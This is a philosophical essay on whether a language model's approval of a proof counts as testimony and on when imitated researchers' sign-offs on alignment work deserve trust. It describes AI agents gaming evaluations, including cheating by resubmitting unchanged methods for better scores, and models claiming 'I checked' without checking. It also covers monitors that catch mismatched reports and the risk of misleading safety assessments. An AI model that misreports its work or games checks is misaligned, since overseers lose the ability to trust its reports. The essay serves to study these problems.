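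A defender of transmission can reply that biologists knew about human evolution and the teacher merely passed on their knowledge. The philosopher Peter Graham devised a case that blocks this reply. On a school trip, a creationist teacher who is skilled at identifying fossils finds one that shows early humans once lived in the area, which nobody knew before. The teacher tells the pupils this without believing it, and they seem to be the first people to know it.

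The defender can instead claim only that testimony passes on the speaker's warrant. The second teacher has excellent evidence for a conclusion they refuse to accept. The weaker claim seems to fit both cases, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a hearer can learn only what the speaker knows.

The reliable imitator resembles the second teacher, because nobody else has checked the new manuscript. If speakers must know what they assert, the imitator can't give the editor knowledge by testimony. It can if speakers need only warrant, provided that a check can give warrant to something that has no beliefs.

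Lackey's view is the most favorable to the reliable imitator, but the teacher in her example has many beliefs, including beliefs about what the scientific evidence shows, and wants to teach her pupils well. The example shows that a speaker can give knowledge through a statement she doesn't believe, which leaves open whether a speaker with no beliefs could do so. Lackey's supporters could reply that the teacher's other beliefs matter to the pupils only because they keep her statements accurate, and that the check keeps the imitator's statements accurate too.

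Models can also resemble the first teacher. If a chatbot correctly gives the boiling point of ethanol, chemists already knew the answer, and a transmission theorist might count the chatbot as a link between them and the user. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* adds that a model's descent from human testimony supports its statements only if people's corrections of their errors survive the selection of the text and the training. The imitator's verdict on a new proof has no such history, because the researcher knew about the proofs in the training data but hasn't read this one.

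### Knowledge from a source that has none

A similar dispute concerns reasoning. According to the principle of *counter-closure*, someone who knows a conclusion only by inferring it from a premise must also know the premise. In the testimonial version, if a hearer knows something only by taking a speaker's word for it, the speaker must know it too.

The philosopher Ted Warfield gave an apparent counterexample to counter-closure, the principle about reasoning. A lecturer counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are actually 52 people, but one changed seats and the lecturer counted them twice. The lecturer seems to know that 100 handouts will be enough, even though the premise is false. Defenders of counter-closure can reply that this knowledge rests on a true belief instead, such as that there are about 53 people.

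An editor could make a similar mistake by reasoning, "The reviewer read this proof and believes it is sound, so it is sound." If the reviewer is the reliable imitator, only the part about belief is false. An editor who corrects it still has the result of a good check, just as the lecturer still has enough handouts for 52 people. If the reviewer is the imitator that cannot check, the editor is wrong to think it followed the proof, and correcting that leaves only the general rate of sound proofs to support the conclusion.

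The editor can also avoid the dispute by reasoning, "This program approved the proof, and its approvals reliably depend on whether proofs are sound, so this one is sound." The editor can know both premises without assuming that the program knows anything, so counter-closure doesn't rule out learning from a model in this way. However, the editor is then inferring from evidence rather than simply taking the model's word.

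### Can a model assert anything?

On most accounts, speakers testify by *asserting*, or stating something as true. Someone who reads a sentence aloud to test a microphone, for example, asserts nothing. If models can't assert, their output may not be testimony even when it is reliable.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for an entity to make assertions. First, its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, meaning roughly that they serve to provide true or informative statements. Second, the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They conclude that models with only pre-training fail the first requirement, while models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but still fail the second.

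Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that the second requirement has three parts: hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Training on human ratings may satisfy the first two. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the need for the third with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but it seems odd to say that it asserts anything or that its users can punish it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility would probably be bad for a model only if it were conscious or cared about something.

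Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may understand little about her listener's beliefs or the norms of assertion. They call this *proto-assertion* and place chatbots in the same category, without claiming that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways. Unlike the self-calibrating thermometer, chatbots can defend, explain and withdraw their statements, and they switch between reporting facts and telling stories.

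They also cite evidence that models have internal states somewhat like beliefs. In one study, researchers found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether statements were true. Changing these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. So the stipulation that the reliable imitator has no beliefs may be too simple for real models.

Proto-assertion is a better description of what chatbots do than a strict yes or no on whether they assert, but it doesn't settle whether the editor should take a chatbot's word. In Williams and Bayne's example, the adult uses background knowledge to infer that the toddler went to the zoo. An editor who needs background knowledge to interpret a model's approval is doing what a reductionist about testimony requires.

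*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about how well language models grasp the norms of assertion. It tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as *Moore's paradox*. Like people, the models generally rated these sentences as more sensible than contradictions but less sensible than ordinary sentences. When the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet, the models' acceptance of these sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on and 40 with it off.

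But when the researchers asked the models what a speaker could say in various situations, and separately what her words revealed about her situation, the answers often didn't match. The name "Moore" appeared in some models' reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. The questions were about an imaginary speaker, so the results don't show whether models follow the requirement in their own statements. They do suggest that a model could identify "I checked the proof, but I don't believe it is sound" as an odd review without treating its own "I checked" as a claim it had to justify.

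### Respect, rules and meaning

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a different argument against assertion by models. It has three main premises:

1. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge by cooperating with a hearer.
2. Cooperation requires *discursive respect*, a disposition to give the hearer's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly.
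3. Current models cannot have discursive respect.

Almotahari supports the third premise by asking what people owe chatbots. When one person shows another discursive respect in a joint activity, the other ought to return it, so someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology. But a user who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for the user, since the user would otherwise have to return it.

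A critic could reply that perhaps users owe chatbots nothing because chatbots can't be hurt, even if their training has made them take account of what users want to know. Almotahari accepts that the ability to be harmed may be what matters here, but holds that a disposition that created no obligation would not play the same role as respect. The argument therefore depends heavily on moral standing, whereas the editor wants to know whether the verdict depends on the proof.

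The argument also allows that the editor could learn from a model. Almotahari compares models with reliable clocks and with macaques, whose signals can convey knowledge without anyone giving their word. If this is right, the reliable imitator can inform the editor, but not by giving its word as the researcher does.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, expect philosophers to find current theories of assertion too closely tied to human beings. They predict that a more general notion will fit machine-learning systems. They don't develop one, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. Williams and Bayne object that someone would have to build the new theory and show it to be better than existing ones.

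Cappelen and Dever list several rules that philosophers have proposed for assertion, and the choice of rule affects how often the proof-checkers break it. The *truth rule* requires speakers to assert only what is true, so the imitator that cannot check breaks it in about 30% of its approvals. The *warrant rule* requires speakers to have warrant for what they assert, so the same imitator breaks it in all of its approvals. The reliable imitator usually satisfies the truth rule and arguably satisfies the warrant rule. The *knowledge rule* permits speakers to assert only what they know, and on the usual view that knowledge requires belief, the reliable imitator always breaks it.

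Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, which models plausibly lack. One reply is that a model's words get their meaning from the people whose usage it has learned, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject a reply of this kind. Even if the imitator's "sound" has no literal meaning, it could still be a useful sign, just as a fuel gauge's reading is useful though the gauge intends nothing.

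### Are a model's statements bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used *bullshit* to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep the truth in mind to hide it, a bullshitter ignores it. Some philosophers argue that the term describes chatbots better than "hallucination", which suggests that a model usually perceives the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it. They reason that developers designed chatbots to write convincing text and that chatbots can't care about truth, so even their true statements are bullshit.

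The argument has a weaker and a stronger version. *Soft bullshit* requires only a lack of concern for truth, while *hard bullshit* also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. The stronger version is harder to defend because it requires models, or at least their design, to have something like intentions.

The strongest objection to the weaker charge is that developers' aims have changed. A model that only predicts text may have no function beyond producing likely words. But developers who reward correct answers select models partly for being right, which is why Butlin and Viebahn allow that such models may have a descriptive function. Because the developers cared about truth, the model's statements can depend on the truth even if the model doesn't care about it.

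Almotahari suspects that calling language models bullshitters gives them too much credit. A human bullshitter understands how truth ought to govern assertion but ignores it, and Almotahari doubts that current models have this understanding.

The charge of bullshit fits the imitator that cannot check proofs, since its verdict doesn't depend on the manuscript. It also technically applies to the reliable imitator, which doesn't care about anything, including the truth. But indifference to the truth is a strong reason to expect errors from a person, not from the reliable imitator, so an editor who rejected its reviews as bullshit would be ignoring good evidence.

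### Quasi-testimony and borrowed speakers

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller propose the term *quasi-testimony* for some machine outputs. As Williams and Bayne report, an output qualifies if the machine's design makes it resemble testimony closely enough to the people who receive it, and if it conforms to an epistemic norm like those for human testimony. Freiman and Miller support this with the example of an airport loudspeaker. If a passenger can learn from an employee's announcement that a flight is boarding, it seems the passenger can also learn this from a computer that announces it in the same words.

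Almotahari replies that the passenger's knowledge has a different explanation in each case, because the employee cooperates with the passenger and the computer doesn't. He makes an exception for an employee who recites announcements mindlessly. Williams and Bayne object that quasi-testimony also covers loudspeakers and time stamps on photographs, so the concept doesn't capture what is distinctive about chatbots.

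Others doubt that a new category is useful. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI systems can give testimony and argues that this makes "quasi-testimony" unnecessary. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks revising the concept of testimony does little to answer practical questions, such as when to rely on a model. He suggests reasoning about models *as if* they were human testifiers, while keeping track of the relevant differences. For the proof-checkers, the most important difference would be that "I checked" is good evidence of a check when the researcher writes it, but may not be when an imitator does.

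The reliable imitator's reviews would probably count as quasi-testimony under Freiman and Miller's definition. The other imitator's reviews resemble testimony just as closely, but they violate any norm that requires verdicts to track the truth.

A person might also assert something through the model. Williams and Bayne describe an example from Philip Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes. Similarly, a police department might take responsibility for fines that its software issues. This works less well for a general chatbot, because usually no one has seen or endorsed the particular answer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can make sense of their conversations with chatbots only by attributing the speech acts to the chatbots themselves. It concludes that philosophers must either broaden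 their notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak.

### Reading a model like a thermometer

People learn a lot from things that don't assert anything. Almotahari cites Edward Craig's distinction between an *informant*, who tells people things, and an *indicator*, which people learn from by observing it. A colleague who says that it is raining is an informant, and her wet umbrella is an indicator. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and compares learning from it with learning from scientific instruments and measuring devices.

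A user needs some reason to think a thermometer's readings depend on the temperature in order to learn from it. An editor who treats a model like a thermometer likewise needs evidence that its verdicts depend on whether proofs are sound. A reductionist would ask for much the same evidence before trusting the model as a speaker, so the editor should do nearly the same thing on either view.

The main difficulty in comparing a model to an instrument such as a thermometer is that a model may write "I checked", while a thermometer doesn't describe how it got its reading. A person who says "I checked" makes a further claim and is answerable for it. When an instrument displays those words, they are part of its output, and they are evidence of a check only if they appear more often when a check has taken place. The imitator that cannot check writes them with every approval, so they are no evidence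 of a check. If a developer set up a program to print "I checked" only after formal verification software had accepted the proof, the words would be as informative as a working indicator light.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that researchers can now search training data to find out who put a sentence into a model and at what stage. But this does not show whether the model's report about itself tracks any real state. Even if the reliable imitator copied "I checked" from the researcher's reviews, its claim could still be true.

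Make-believe helps explain why a sentence like "I checked the proof" misleads people. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* points out that the same words can be correct within a game of make-believe and false about the world. The sentence may be what the character of a careful reviewer would write, even when no check has taken place.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account leaves too little difference between chatbots and calculators. Unlike calculators, chatbots can answer questions about their results. An editor might ask why Lemma 4 holds and receive a clear argument. Unless the editor can follow that argument, and so has their own reason to accept the lemma, they still have to rely on the model as a speaker or an instrument.

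### The three reviewers compared

The table shows whether each view allows the editor to come to know, from an approval, that a sound proof is sound.

| View | Researcher | Imitator that cannot check | Reliable imitator without beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Yes, with independent reasons to trust her | No | Yes, with independent evidence of reliability |
| Anti-reductionism | Yes, unless there is a reason for doubt | No | Without such evidence, only if the presumption covers models |
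| The speaker must know | Yes | No | Not by testimony |
| The speaker must have warrant | Yes | No | Yes, if its check counts as warrant |
| Reliable statements suffice | Yes | No | Yes, if something without beliefs can testify |
| Assertion requires sanctions or respect | Yes | No | Not by assertion, but possibly as a reliable signal |
| Instrument reading | Yes, though she is also an informant | No | Yes, with evidence of reliability |

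On all of these views, the editor does not gain knowledge from the imitator that cannot check. They disagree about the reliable imitator, but much of that disagreement is about how the editor would learn from it, because the editor can use its review as evidence even if it isn't testimony. The practical difference is that only a presumption in favor of testimony would let the editor believe a new model before seeing its record.

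A good record may not be enough, though. Suppose that 98% of the proofs a journal receives are sound. The imitator that cannot check proofs would then be right in 98% of its approvals, about as often as the researcher was in the original case. The editor would still learn nothing from its approval about the proof in question. The editor would be like someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets and expects to lose. That expectation is reasonable, but many philosophers deny that the ticket holder *knows*, before the draw, that the ticket will lose. Lackey's view would count these approvals as a source of knowledge unless "reliable" means that the verdict depends on the proof, not just that it is usually right.

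The imitator that can check half of the proofs is harder to classify. Its approvals are reliable when they follow a real check but not when they are guesses, and the editor can't tell which is which. In a familiar philosophical example, a driver sees a real barn and believes it is one, unaware that most of the "barns" nearby are painted fronts. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, because the driver could easily have looked at a fake one and believed the same. Similarly, an editor who accepts an approval based on a real check may not know that the proof is sound, because the next approval, in the same words, may be a guess. A trustworthy record of which proofs the imitator had checked would remove this difficulty, since the editor could then rely on those approvals alone.

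## What would make an imitated researcher's sign-off on alignment work worth trusting?

Evidence that an imitator has done its checks matters even more in alignment research than at a journal. If the imitator signs off without doing them, a developer might release a dangerous system, believing that someone has examined it.

### Proposals that rely on imitated researchers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed having AI imitate human deliberation. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), he imagined a person answering questions with the help of a machine that gives the answers that person would give with the same help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to approximate this. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model and combines the answers. The model learns to imitate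 the combined answer, and the process repeats with the improved model.

If someone asked such a system whether a training method was safe, the imitated researcher at the top would approve it based on answers from copies below. One copy might have to decide whether a lemma holds. The real researcher would have read the lemma, but a copy that couldn't follow it would guess, and the imitated researcher at the top would receive that guess as a finding. Even good sign-offs become less reliable when combined. Suppose a conclusion needs ten separate proofs, each approved by a copy that, like the researcher, is right 97.9% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten proofs are sound about 81% of the time, compared with about 3% for copies that cannot check proofs.

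*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers asking a predictive model for alignment research that people have not written yet. A user might give it the title page of a paper dated some years ahead and let it continue. The predicted paper could approve a method because "our experiments confirmed it". Human researchers would have run those experiments, but the model can only predict what they would report. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that the model may predict that AI systems will be writing such papers by then, and so imitate a dangerous AI instead of a careful person.

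The AI company Conjecture wants to copy how people reason as well as what they write. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An explainer, *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, says a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A later page from Conjecture recommends building systems from components trained for specific tasks and using language models sparingly. A proof-checker built this way would work through steps like the researcher's before approving a proof, and a reader could look for the step where it examined each lemma. That would be an advantage, but Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the system would copy the steps that justify the researcher's verdict.

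### What people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a more direct form of imitation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Developers would train an AI on the work of a top researcher, "Bob", until they trusted it to act like Bob even on questions whose answers they couldn't judge. Carlsmith considers it very much an open question whether this would work, because the developers would have Bob's writing but not his thoughts.

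Most real evaluations judge both a piece of work and the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this assumes that the suspect couldn't have invented such a good story, as a superintelligent suspect could. Similarly, people who review a colleague's research usually have reason to think that the colleague was trying to get it right, but they may not have this reason with an AI.

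Carlsmith then sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number improves. In what he calls "normal science", which includes mathematics, experiments and formal methods help experts agree. *Conceptual research* has no experiments or formal methods to help, so people can only think and argue about it. He puts much experimental alignment research in normal science, but considers threat models, overall strategies and *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) largely conceptual.

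The proof-checking example is therefore one of the easier cases, because the proof is written down. If the researcher approves a safety case because no important danger seems to be missing, she may be relying on a judgment she has never written down, and no quick test will show whether she was right. Comparing two experts' answers, as Johnson and colleagues suggest, would also help less, because that method treats disagreement between experts as noise, and experts often disagree about such work.

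Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest of alignment research. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good at alignment research as the best people won't require major conceptual advances, though he accepts that arguing for its safety is partly a conceptual task.

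### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic about plans like Carlsmith's. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. Even experimental work involves judgments, such as which behaviors to test for and what a result implies about a model in use. When developers train agents to win reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Some may also be errors people seldom make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

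Researchers in other sciences correct many such errors over time, but an error in alignment research may come to light only after a developer has deployed the system, when it could be too late. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because its progress eventually shows up in measures such as revenue, whereas people can judge alignment only with their own faulty judgment.

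Bowkis and colleagues also warn that correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. They imagine ten papers that all find a new model safe and all assume the persona selection model, the theory that Marks and colleagues proposed. To see how much this could matter, suppose a reader starts with even odds that the new model is safe, and each paper doubles those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance that the new model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if the reader, after reading all ten, still sees a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing, the chance that the new model is unsafe is about 10%.

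Carlsmith also expects conceptual work to cause the most trouble. His proposed experiments would show whether reviewers can find planted mistakes, but they would provide less evidence about mistakes that survived training because reviewers tend to miss them.

### What can accompany a sign-off

A sign-off is worth more if it comes with something that a reader can examine separately.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
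|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether it is the right statement, or a new or important one |
| Code with logs | What ran and what came out | Whether it was the right experiment, and anything the logs omit |
| Repeated experiment | The result was not a single accident or an invention | Mistakes common to both attempts |
| Record of past approvals | How often similar approvals were right | Whether this one is right, or whether a new kind of work is different |
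| A named person who examined the work | Someone judged it and will answer for it | How well they looked and how much they understood |

### Proofs that a computer has checked

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof.

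The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found it in an internal audit. If someone had translated the faulty step into Lean, the proof checker would have rejected it.

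If a result has a Lean proof, readers don't need to trust the model's "I checked", because anyone can rerun the check. But Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody has to confirm that the statement matches what the authors meant. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that a model will never reveal a password. The formal statement might be that the password never appears in the model's output. Even with a valid proof of that statement, the model could still reveal the password by spelling it backwards.

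Lean also can't show that a result is original or interesting. Of the ten results OpenAI released in August, two of the most exciting used existing ideas without properly citing them, according to experts cited by Scientific American. After the October release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of the number theory manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says that only seven seemed notable to him, and that just one had a Lean proof.

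### Research with a score

Few alignment claims are stated formally enough to prove, but some can be tested. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of misbehavior that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and "concealing uncertainty", in which a model answers confidently instead of signaling what it doesn't know.

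For each kind of problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. An agent would propose a method and train the model with it for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected the method if it had significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues made it hard for the agents to report work they hadn't done. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and could not change the description afterwards. A monitor compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. Papers by earlier systems had this kind of mismatch, and reviewers often needed the code and logs to find faults. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark for each problem entirely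 secret.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. The figures for concealing uncertainty and hallucination were 39% and 40%. These scores are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality. The secret benchmarks are better evidence, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten of them.

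The study is weaker evidence that the agents outperform people. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the 28 human researchers. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and the researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas.

A researcher could reasonably sign off, based on this study, on the claim that a method reduces deception on certain tests. That wouldn't establish that the method makes a model honest, just as a valid Lean proof doesn't establish that the theorem is the right one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are only proxies for behavior in real use, and that their findings may not extend to the hard-to-supervise work that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting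 model closed 65% of the gap, close to the released model's 72%, but this was measured on the same kind of automated audit whose results Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve.

### Repetition, track records and people who answer for the work

Repeating an experiment helps only if researchers report every attempt. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported for the ten problems came from detected cheating. But the monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some blind spots.

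A track record also has to include failures. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or about 9%. According to Infobae, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. If OpenAI also released the failed attempts, outsiders could learn how often the model reports failure and how often it writes a confident but wrong proof.

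Even a complete record takes a long time to build, because an editor would need to see about 150 correct approvals in a row to be 95% confident that an imitator's approvals are wrong less than 2% of the time. Alignment researchers may never learn whether many of their approvals were right, and a record on small models might not apply to a much more capable one. Good calibration also can't make up for skipped checks.

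A person's sign-off on a result adds little unless that person has examined it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. When another OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture in May 2026, Bloom put his name to a paper verifying the result, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). Bloom's sign-off is worth more than Weil's announcement because Bloom had the relevant expertise and examined the argument.

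But people can do this for only a limited amount of work. Infobae reports that the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

If an imitated Bob approved a safety case, the developers could check its formal arguments with Lean and its measurements with logs and repeated runs. They would still have to decide whether those results meant the system was safe to deploy. The imitator could suggest which assumptions to examine first, but a person would have to examine them and answer for the decision. If nobody could follow the argument, that person's signature would not make it safer to rely on.
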